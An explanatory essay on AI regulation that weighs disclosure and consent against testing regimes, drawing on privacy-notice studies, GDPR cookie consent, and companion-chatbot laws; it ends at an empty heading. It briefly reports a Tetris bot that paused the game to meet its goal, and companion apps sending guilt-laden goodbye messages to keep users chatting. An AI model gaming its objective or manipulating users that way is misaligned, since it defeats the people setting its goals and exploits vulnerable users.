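# Testing AI Systems Before and After Release, Compared with Disclosure and Consent

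## Two ways to regulate an AI system

Two models recur in laws that regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Disclosure-and-consent rules require a company to inform people about a system and, often, to get their agreement, leaving them to judge the risk. Privacy policies are a familiar result of such rules. Under a testing regime, such as drug approval, someone examines the system against a standard, and a bad result has a legal or practical consequence. Many laws mix the two models, and legislatures can also ban a use outright or leave the courts to deal with harm.

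The duties fall on developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them on or for other people. A deployer might be a hospital, an employer or a welfare office. The people affected often deal only with the deployer and have never heard of the developer.

### How disclosure and consent work

The company informs people through a notice, a label or a published document. Each person then decides whether to go ahead. Afterwards, a regulator or a court can check whether the company gave the information and whether it was true. No official has to decide whether the system is any good, so a company that accurately describes a bad system has complied.

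How well disclosure works depends largely on who receives the information. Disclosure to users works through their choices, so they need to understand the information and have an alternative to the system. Disclosure to the public works indirectly, since a journalist, researcher or competitor has to pick up the information and the company has to care what they write. Disclosure to regulators requires officials who can check the information and have the power to act on it.

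American legislators have tried all of these. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues cite a 2024 California bill that required companies training AI on personal data to register with the state and document that data, and another that required developers to publish documentation of their training data. They think many such bills are sound but offer little protection alone. Part of their reasoning comes from Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who observed that seeing inside a system does not give people the power to govern it, and that exposure changes little when the decision-makers have nothing to fear from it. Transparency also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out whether it matters. Experiments on privacy notices have tried to measure this burden.

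Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, doubts that the most basic form of disclosure, in which developers hand over their code, would reveal much. The code may be too complex for an outsider to follow. A variable that looks neutral may stand in for a forbidden one, such as race, and developers may have included one that looks discriminatory to correct a bias in the training data. Yoo would therefore have companies also disclose where their data came from, how they tested the system before release and how it behaves afterwards, most of which requires someone to test the system.

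### Four choices in a testing regime

Whoever designs a testing regime has to settle who tests, against what, when, and what follows a failure.

The tester can be the developer, an outside firm or the state. In a conformity assessment, a product's maker or an outside body shows before sale that the product meets legal requirements. An audit is a structured examination of a system or company against stated criteria by someone other than the team responsible. The US government tests AI through CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Developers know their systems best but also have the most reason to pass them. The alternatives have problems too. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) argues that no US agency then had the position or resources to audit AI, and warns that the independence and accuracy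 of private auditors are notoriously hard to guarantee.

Setting a standard for testing is harder than it looks, because whatever the standard leaves out goes untested. Yoo gives the example of a seat belt that passed a crash test but later failed when testers shifted the test weight, which changed the angle of the pull on the floor anchors. A standard for fairness is even harder to set, because computer scientists define fairness in several ways and some of the definitions cannot all hold at once. A known standard also encourages gaming. Programmers once told a bot to play Tetris for as long as possible, and it paused the game. Companies can likewise tailor a product to a test, and this gets easier the more they know about the test. Yoo's call for disclosure about testing is therefore in some tension with the testing itself, as he acknowledges.

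Pre-deployment testing examines a system before its release or use. Post-deployment testing examines a system in use, through monitoring, repeat tests, audits and incident reports, which notify an authority that a system has caused, or nearly caused, harm. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) illustrates the harm that can come from acting late. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority prohibited Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT, when many people already relied on them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the orders were warranted, but they report that users suffered emotional distress, so the regulator risked harm whether it acted or not.

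Systems tested early still need to be tested again. Complex systems behave at scale in ways that nobody foresaw from their parts. Yoo gives the example of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when a trader's error set off a cascade of automated trades that drove market indices down 9 to 10 percent in four and a half minutes. Nobody would have predicted it by reviewing a single trading program.

Failure can lead to bad publicity, a fine, an order to repair or withdraw the product, or a refusal to let it on the market. The strictest arrangement is licensing, under which a product or company may not operate until an authority approves it. Malgieri and Pasquale want licensing for high-risk AI because companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. Under their proposal, such a system would be unlawful until its provider had shown that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate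 and correctable. Authorities could start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, for instance systems that more than a million people use or are affected by, and licence fees could help pay for the regulator. Testers can measure accuracy, but licensing officials would have to make a political judgement about whether a system is appropriate.

### Four questions about any system

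How much protection either model gives depends on the system, and four questions bring out the differences:

- Capability: what can the system do, including what its makers did not intend?
- Affected people: who bears its effects, whether or not they use it or agreed to it?
- Control: who, if anyone, has the power to override, correct, restrict or stop it?
- Redress: what can a harmed person obtain, whether an explanation, a correction, a human review or compensation?

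European law already contains a similar list. Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, add uses to an annex of "high-risk" AI systems, which face special obligations from 2 December 2027. Paragraph 2 lists the criteria, (a) to (k), that the Commission must consider.

| Question | Related criteria in Article 7(2) |
|---|---|
| Capability | Intended purpose (a); nature and amount of data (c); degree of autonomy (d) |
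| Affected people | Extent of use (b); intensity of possible harm, and whether it could reach many people or fall disproportionately on one group (f); dependence on the outcome without a reasonable way to opt out (g); imbalance of power, or vulnerability through age, knowledge or economic circumstances (h) |
| Control | Possibility for a human to override the system (d); ease of correcting or reversing the outcome (i) |
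| Redress | Effective remedies in existing EU law, leaving out claims for damages (k) |

The Commission must also weigh harm that has already occurred (e), the benefits of the system (j) and other EU laws that prevent or reduce the risk (k).

The match is inexact in places. Intended purpose is narrower than capability, and it fits poorly with a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time), because buyers find uses that the developer never listed. Under the text, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse, whatever technical fix exists.

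The European Commission applies the criteria in Article 7(2) to kinds of use, not to individual products. A new use qualifies for the list only if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already on it. The Commission's first review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), states that the Commission has some discretion in applying the criteria and that many member states saw no need for changes yet.

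### One system under both models

A welfare office might buy software that scores sickness benefit claims for signs of fraud. The software flags the claims with the highest scores, and a case handler investigates them before the office pays. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classes such software as high-risk even though a human decides whether the claim is fraudulent, because a flag can lead to extra scrutiny, delay or refusal.

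Say the office receives 200,000 claims a year, of which 4,000 are fraudulent. The software flags 3,000 of the fraudulent claims and 7,000 of the 196,000 honest ones. Now suppose that 19,600 of the honest claimants have irregular earnings. The software flags 2,940 of them, or 15 percent. Among all other honest claimants it flags 2.3 percent. (These figures are invented, like the office.)

Under disclosure and consent, the office tells each applicant that software screens claims for fraud and asks the applicant to agree. An applicant who refuses goes without the money. Offering a manual check instead would give applicants more of a choice, but they couldn't tell which route is safer. A regulator can later punish the office for sending no notice or a false one. But the office could truthfully announce that the software catches three of every four fraudulent claims without revealing that 70 percent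 of the people it flags are honest. Publishing the code might not help either. If the software treats a recent change of employer as a warning sign, that variable looks harmless until someone compares the results for different groups. Hartzog (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that people who know a system is in use may still be unable to do much about it.

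Under a testing regime, the law might require an outside laboratory to run the software on old claims whose outcome the office knows. If the standard allows the software to flag at most 5 percent of honest claimants, it passes with 3.6 percent. If the same limit applies to every large group of claimants, the software fails because it flags 15 percent of honest claimants in one group, and the office may not switch it on. The developer removes the change-of-employer variable, the laboratory repeats the test, and every group comes in under the limit. After launch, the office investigates a random sample of claims every three months. When seasonal work patterns change and false flags rise above 5 percent again, the office must suspend the software.

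This is much better for the claimants, but it has weaknesses. If past investigators looked harder at some groups, the old case files will show more fraud in those groups. The 5 percent limit is somebody's choice, and it still permits 9,800 false flags a year. A low average error rate also doesn't help a claimant who is wrongly flagged when rent is due on Friday. Kaminski writes in *The Developing Law of AI* that risk regulation, the family of rules that includes testing, generally aims to reduce harm at the collective level rather than give individuals recourse. The claimant needs a right to a quick human review, which the legislature has to write separately.

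### The case for each

Disclosure is inexpensive because a company can write a notice in a week and the state needs no laboratory. It also allows for people wanting different things. Someone who uses a chatbot to write limericks can sensibly accept errors that a lawyer drafting a contract could not. Most important, the regulator doesn't need to know the right answer, which is an advantage while experts still disagree about how to measure the risk. Disclosure works best when the user alone bears the consequences, alternatives exist, and mistakes do little harm.

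The benefit office meets none of those conditions. According to Recital 58 of the EU AI Act, people who apply for public assistance typically depend on it and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority. Testing can protect them even if they do not understand fraud scores. It can also protect people who never had a chance to make an agreement with any company, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car. Testing also saves effort, because one competent examination serves everybody, whereas disclosure leaves each reader to repeat the work.

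### Whether governments can carry them out

Guha and colleagues judge proposals by their technical feasibility (whether agreed engineering methods are available) and their institutional feasibility (whether the government can develop and implement the rule). They find difficulties in all four of the main American proposals, including registration, which would require developers to list their models or themselves on an official register.

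| Proposal | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies may be unable to collect the information | Agencies need experts to identify and verify what matters | May defeat its own purpose, do nothing, or burden some companies disproportionately |
| Registration | Criteria may not track risk | Volume, evasion, coordination between agencies | May undermine independent evaluation |
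| Licensing | Hard to set standards that fit every application | Supervision and enforcement | May protect established companies from competition |
| Auditing | Hard to find uniform, workable criteria | Keeping auditors independent | Effective but expensive |

Disclosure rules can be harder to carry out than they sound. If a rule required every AI system to explain its predictions, developers would face several problems: existing methods struggled with the most advanced systems, experts disagreed about the methods, and explanations could reduce accuracy. Guha and colleagues advise the US government to begin by filling gaps in its knowledge, for example through reports of adverse events, and to find ways of overseeing private auditors. They would avoid creating a new super-agency for AI.

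Hartzog and colleagues see the greater danger in lawmakers stopping too early. They call a policy a "half measure" if it is not forceful or decisive enough for the risks. Their examples include transparency, technical fixes such as bias reduction, voluntary ethics codes and individual control. Audits, assessments and certifications are often half measures too, because companies have learned to turn them into box-checking. The objection therefore applies to weak testing as well as disclosure. They want testing before release, comparable to what drug makers undergo, and again afterwards, with liability for foreseeable harm. In a footnote they caution that this is not necessarily an endorsement of licensing, although they later describe licensing as a potentially powerful correction to harmful business models.

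They also argue that accuracy can make a system more dangerous, because the powerful have more use for a system that works. Face recognition that never errs, for example, is a better tool for surveillance. They would ban some uses without testing them, including emotion recognition, social scoring and fully automated hiring and firing. A laboratory can establish that the welfare office's software flags fewer than 5 percent of honest claimants in every group, but the legislature should decide whether the office should score sick people for fraud at all.

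## Privacy notices and consent to data use

Data protection has been the longest test of disclosure and consent. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US health department proposed a code for computerised records about people. Under the code, organisations would keep no secret databases, let people see and correct their own records, ask them before using their data for a new purpose, and guard against misuse. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a longer list of such "fair information" principles in 1980. European legislators built on them in a 1995 directive and in its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018.

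The United States took a lighter approach to the internet. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer protection agency, encouraged websites to publish privacy policies but left the content to them. McDonald and Cranor report in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* that in 1998 about 92 percent of American commercial websites collected personal data and only 14 percent gave notice of their practices. A company that published a policy had to keep to it. The FTC even pursued Cartmanager, which had no policy of its own, for renting out the customer lists of online shops that had promised not to sell them. But companies that made few promises faced little risk of FTC action.

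### Consent in Europe, and how to do without it

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. One is consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) sets out what this means for a website. Continuing to browse or leaving a pre-ticked box alone does not count as consent. The website must ask before it collects the data, state each purpose, name the organisations that will use the data, and make it as easy to withdraw consent as to give it. It must also be able to prove that each person consented.

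Companies can often use personal data without asking for consent by relying on "legitimate interests". The company has to identify a lawful interest, such as preventing fraud or improving a product, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people concerned. Those people can object, but the company does the weighing itself, and an authority or a court may never check the result.

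A separate directive covers cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. It requires consent for any that the service does not strictly need, which is why Europeans see so many cookie banners.

### Who reads the notices

McDonald and Cranor worked out in 2008 how long it would take to read privacy policies. The policies of 75 popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed. They estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 websites a year. Reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours a year (range 181 to 304), or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. They valued the lost time at $781 billion a year nationally, compared with $21 billion for all online advertising.

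The number of websites visited in a year is the weakest part of McDonald and Cranor's 244-hour estimate. Nielsen, which measures audiences, had only weekly and monthly figures, so they had to extrapolate to a year. Others have inflated the result, including Ben-Shahar (2017), who told the US Congress in *The Failure of Transparency* that the reading would take 76 days of full-time work. At eight hours a day, 244 hours is about 30 days. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, people would need about three working days a year to read documents that nobody can negotiate.

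People often skip or skim privacy policies. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) describes an experiment in which 543 students were invited to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of the students, 74 percent skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. All of them then saw the terms of service, and 98 percent missed the clauses that let NameDrop share their data with the National Security Agency and their employers, and take their first-born child as payment.

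*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) found similar results among 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Of these participants, 77.6 percent skipped the policy, and 83.4 percent accepted terms that included giving up a kidney or other "redundant organ". They thought they were reviewing a website before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they may have been more careless than usual.

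Some economists have argued that disclosure can work even if hardly anyone reads it, because sellers will offer decent terms to avoid losing the few who do. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, so few that a seller could lose them all without noticing, and most of those read only a small part of it. Marotta-Wurgler adds, in NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print*, that displaying the contracts more prominently did not significantly increase readership.

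### Whether simpler notices help

The obvious remedy is a shorter, clearer notice. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested this in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* with a survey about risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which people might be expected to care about privacy. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, respondents saw one of six versions of the same policy, which followed the recommended techniques for clear writing to different degrees, while a control group saw a blank screen. Even the clearest version told respondents that the researchers would sell their answers and give them to insurance companies.

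Ben-Shahar and Chilton found that simplifying privacy notices had "little or no effect" on what people understood, what they were willing to share, or what rights they thought they had. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that privacy notices are useless, so the two sent colleagues a draft of the paper before collecting any data to forestall suspicion of bias.

Reading a policy carefully may not be enough either. At the same conference, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler presented an experiment in which 1,441 Americans read either vague or explicit extracts from Facebook's and Google's policies. The wording made no measurable difference. Participants believed they had authorised Google to analyse their email whichever version they read, although many found the practice highly intrusive.

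However, Nouwens and colleagues cite a test in which a standard privacy label, modelled on nutrition labels, helped people find information faster and more accurately. So a good label helps people who are looking for information, but most people who sign up for a service just want to use it.

### What cookie banners measure

A cookie banner at least asks people to choose. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the banners on a German shopping website and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. When a banner listed several categories of cookies, 83.55 percent of the visitors who made a choice accepted every category if the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16 percent if the boxes were empty.

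The effect across all visitors was smaller because most ignored the banner. About 30 percent of phone users and 10 percent of desktop users accepted everything when the boxes were pre-ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent when they were empty. Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners, gave Utz and colleagues three million records from 2,000 other websites. Acceptance in those records was 98.84 percent with ticked boxes and 5.59 percent without. The websites had chosen their own settings, so this was not an experiment, but the results make it unlikely that the German shop was unusual.

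Some visitors also misunderstood the question. Utz and colleagues asked 94 people what would happen if they declined, and 28 thought they would not be able to use the website.

Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 US residents a browser extension that showed them consent banners as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The group was small, young and well educated, but every participant saw every design, so differences between people cannot explain the result. Only 17 of the 1,280 responses selected particular purposes or companies, although the law requires consent to be specific.

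Nouwens and colleagues checked consent banners on 680 popular British websites against three minimum legal conditions: users must take a clear action, refusing must be as easy as accepting, and no optional box may be ticked in advance. Only 11.8 percent met all three. Among websites that listed the companies receiving the data, the median number of companies was 315. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports an inspection of 300 news websites, 297 of which used "dark patterns", designs that steer people towards a choice.

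Regulators can act against such designs. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine for Google, whose banner hid the option to refuse behind an extra click. But visitors can't see some violations. In one study that Nouwens and colleagues cite, 12.3 percent of 1,426 websites recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. Researchers discovered this by testing the websites, which no visitor could reasonably do.

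### Training AI on posts and chats

If defaults are this powerful, whoever sets the default largely decides the outcome. This matters for AI because developers want more personal data than they could ever collect by asking.

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train AI on the public posts and comments of its adult users in the EU, and on their conversations with its chatbot. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, notified users, and offered them a form for objecting. A German consumer organisation asked for an emergency order to stop the training, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025. The judges accepted that training AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive way to do it. They also gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or make them private. Training began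 four days after the ruling. Because the court ruled in urgent proceedings, another court could still decide differently after a full trial.

The German banner experiment suggests that if Meta had used an empty tick-box instead, hardly anyone would have ticked it. This could be because people do not want companies to train on their posts, or because they cannot be bothered to click. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the case for an opt-out depends heavily on the answer.

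In August 2025 Anthropic told users of the consumer versions of its chatbot, Claude, that it would start training on their chats unless they opted out. Existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch for allowing training, already set to "on". If they left it on, Anthropic could also keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. A preset switch would not count as consent under the GDPR, so a company that uses one in Europe needs another legal ground, such as legitimate interests.

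People also have to object before training, because a company can delete a chat from its files, but removing the chat's influence from a finished model is much harder. People could not have foreseen this use when they wrote their older posts. When someone described a holiday on Facebook in 2012, for example, no privacy notice could have mentioned that the post might be used to train a language model.

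### People who agreed to nothing

Users also supply data about others. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a sister's divorce discloses private information about the sister, but only the user has access to the opt-out setting. The GDPR generally requires a company that obtains a person's data from someone else to inform that person, but it makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, as it usually would for a company that trains on billions of posts.

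The problem extends to facts that people never disclosed but that can be inferred from their data. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel (2013) trained a model on the Facebook "Likes" of 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, it correctly identified which was which 88 percent of the time, although few of the gay men had liked anything explicitly gay. The volunteers had agreed to take part, but the owner of such a model can also apply it to people who only liked a band or a brand of crisps. A company could truthfully mention "Likes" in its privacy policy without readers learning what it can infer from them.

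### Rights against automated decisions

European law does offer some protection when a company uses the data to make a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain a human review, give their view and contest the outcome.

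The word "alone" could have excluded most systems, since a company can always have an employee approve the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that the agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 the court ruled for an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of her credit score. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data, and that a formula was not enough. People can also complain to a data protection authority and sue for compensation. These protections correct one case at a time and help only people who find out that a system has made a decision about them.

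California has built a similar set of rights around notice and choice. Its privacy agency completed rules in 2025 for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must:

- tell people before using the technology on them, and explain what it is for
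- let them opt out, with exceptions
- on request, explain the logic of the system and how it led to the outcome.

The right to opt out has wide exceptions. A business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. An employer can also refuse an opt-out for a hiring tool if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer can hardly know that without testing the tool, so this consent rule implicitly depends on testing. The appeal is probably more useful to a rejected applicant than the notice, because few job seekers will turn down an employer over its software.

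### Europe's proposed changes

The European Commission has tried to loosen the rules on cookies and AI training. Its proposal of 19 November 2025, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)*, would have amended the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI systems, subject to conditions. It would also have narrowed the definition of personal data, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. If a company replaced names with codes, the data would no longer count as personal for a recipient who had no means of identifying the people.

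The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in its summary *The Digital Omnibus*, welcomed the AI rule as a clarification and noted that companies would still have to show that their use of data was necessary and collect no more than they needed. The digital rights network EDRi, in a document also titled *The Digital Omnibus*, feared that the rule would create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable.

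The EU's member states have since rejected much of the plan. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a compromise text that circulated in the Council on 21 May 2026 dropped the AI-training rule, the new definition of personal data and the transfer of cookie consent into the GDPR. It kept, with amendments, a proposal to let people set their preferences once and have software pass them on to websites. In June the text was still before the Council, although there was already a provisional deal on a companion proposal to delay parts of the AI Act. Without the AI-training rule, companies could still train on personal data by relying on the general test for legitimate interests, as Meta did in Cologne.

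### Whether any disclosure works

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) attack the use of mandated disclosure in every field, from mortgages to medicine. Ben-Shahar summarizes the argument in his testimony. A disclosure works only if people read it, understand it and know enough to use it, and most people fail at one of these steps. Each new notice also competes with all the others for attention. Legislators keep requiring disclosure because it is cheap and almost no one opposes it. When a disclosure fails, they blame its length, wording or timing and require a better one.

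Critics of notices disagree about what should replace them. Ben-Shahar does not think collecting data is harmful in itself, since most people are happy to exchange their data for services. He would have legislators identify a concrete harm, such as fraud, before regulating. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Comments from Researchers at Boston University and University of Chicago*, share the low opinion of notice and choice but want much more regulation. They would limit how companies may build and use AI. Before releasing a system, developers would also have to make specific claims about it that outsiders could test.

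One reply is that privacy notices matter most to readers other than consumers. *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* (2017) argues that regulators, journalists, researchers and advocates are best placed to police a company's practices and need the detail that a short notice leaves out. This is convincing when a company's conduct breaks a published promise, as Cartmanager's conduct broke its clients' promises, but less so when a policy accurately describes an objectionable practice.

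The best-known evidence that disclosure can change behaviour comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent. The fall in admissions is important because scores might have risen only because inspectors became more generous once a grade was at stake.

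The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades kept people out of hospital is now weak, though the grades may still have made kitchens cleaner. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Southern California had a record salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced, so hospital admissions were bound to fall afterwards. Ho and his colleagues found the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

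A restaurant hygiene grade has advantages that a privacy policy lacks. Diners can read it in a second, they see it on the door when they are choosing where to eat, and they can usually go to another restaurant nearby. The grade is also based on an inspection, while a privacy policy is more like a restaurant's own 2,500-word description of its kitchen. Los Angeles inspectors can also close a dangerous restaurant, so diners' safety doesn't depend only on their own choices.

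## Chatbots that must say they are not human

A notice that a chatbot is a machine avoids the main faults of a privacy policy because it takes two seconds to read and appears during the conversation, when the user can still act on it. Several governments now require such a notice, largely because of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Character.AI and Replika specialise in companions, and many people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for the same purposes.

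### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any operator who offers a companion chatbot to users in the state. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts customer service bots, simple voice assistants and most video game characters. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect SB 243 to cover some general chatbots too, because its definition depends on what a system can do.

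The operator has to tell users that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI girlfriend knows it is a chatbot, so an adult may never see a notice.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The operator does not have to remind a fourteen-year-old who chats from 9:00 to 11:45 p.m. An operator that never asks about age will know of very few minors, so these duties will rarely apply to it.

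The suicide rules protect users of every age. An operator may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must publish the details of the protocol and, from 1 July 2027, send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with its protocols and the number of referrals, which the office will post online.

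The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Fifty thousand referrals could mean that many users are in distress, or that the software is responding to harmless text such as song lyrics. The report also does not have to estimate how many people in danger the software missed. To find that out, someone would have to test the chatbot on conversations in which a user hints at suicide, and SB 243 does not require such a test.

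People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue drew attention because the claims could add up to large sums. But an operator that posts its notices and follows its protocol has not violated the statute, even if a child is harmed. The family would then have to rely on older law, such as negligence.

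### New York and the European Union

New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025. Its definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), is narrower than California's and covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship, remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. The law exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the maker of a general chatbot could argue that it is exempt on grounds that California's law does not provide.

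Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice to every user that the chatbot is not human, whether or not anyone would be misled. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701* adds a duty to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required developers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to ensure that those people are told they are dealing with AI, no later than the first interaction. The rule does not apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The article also requires labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest.

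| | California, SB 243 | New York, 2025 law | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Designed to simulate a relationship | Any that interact directly with people |
| Notice to adults | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | At the start (at most once a day), then every three hours | By the first interaction, unless obvious |
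| Extra notices for minors | Every three hours, if the operator knows their age | None | None |
| Suicide protocol | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Authorities can fine up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The European rule is meant to prevent deception. The American laws are also meant to prevent unhealthy attachment and suicide, but it is much less clear that a notice helps with those.

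### Whether a label changes minds

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether people find a message less persuasive when it is labelled as AI-generated. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write messages in favour of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message, which was attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert, or nobody. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

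The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label might therefore have reduced the effect by a point or two, but probably not by much more. Participants had noticed the label, since 94.6 percent of those who saw it believed it. Among older participants, however, messages with the AI label raised support by about three points less than messages with the human label.

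Earlier experiments produced conflicting results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which readers found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI instead of a human. In another, disclosure made the source seem less competent, but people were just as willing to use its advice. Gallegos and colleagues also chose topics on which few people had firm views and described the AI as an expert, which may have given it some authority.

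A notice is still worth requiring where people might mistake a machine for a person, such as on an automated call or with a fake match on a dating site. Knowing that it is a machine may not change how they argue with it, but it may lead them not to send money. A notice tells most users of companion chatbots something they already know.

### Attachment to a known machine

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

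People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, after adjusting for their initial loneliness. They also socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.03 on a loneliness scale of 1 to 4, −0.05 on a socialising scale of 0 to 5, and 0.10 on a dependence scale of 1 to 5.

Participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more, so these figures do not establish that chatting made anyone lonelier. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial offers little evidence about sessions long enough to trigger a three-hour reminder.

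The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable. At equal usage, people who used the engaging voice became less dependent (by 0.11 points) than people who typed, although this advantage faded with heavy use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who conversed freely. A company could hardly have guessed these effects without testing, and users would not learn about them from a notice that the chatbot is AI.

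Companies can also design a chatbot to discourage people from leaving, even when they know it is not human. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, including appeals to guilt. These messages kept people chatting longer.

Reminders might do harm. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They cite studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots they knew were machines. Some people confide in a chatbot because it will not judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens the attachment. A reminder could confirm to an isolated person that nobody is there. Campos-Castillo adds that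 in extreme cases it might encourage thoughts of dying to join the chatbot, a wish one young person expressed in their last message.

This argument is based on related research, not a trial of reminders, and Laestadius herself calls for studies of when to send or pause them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) provides some support, quoting a participant who felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI". But such sadness could also prompt someone to ring a friend. Legislators have required the reminders without knowing which reaction is more common.

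### Children and people in crisis

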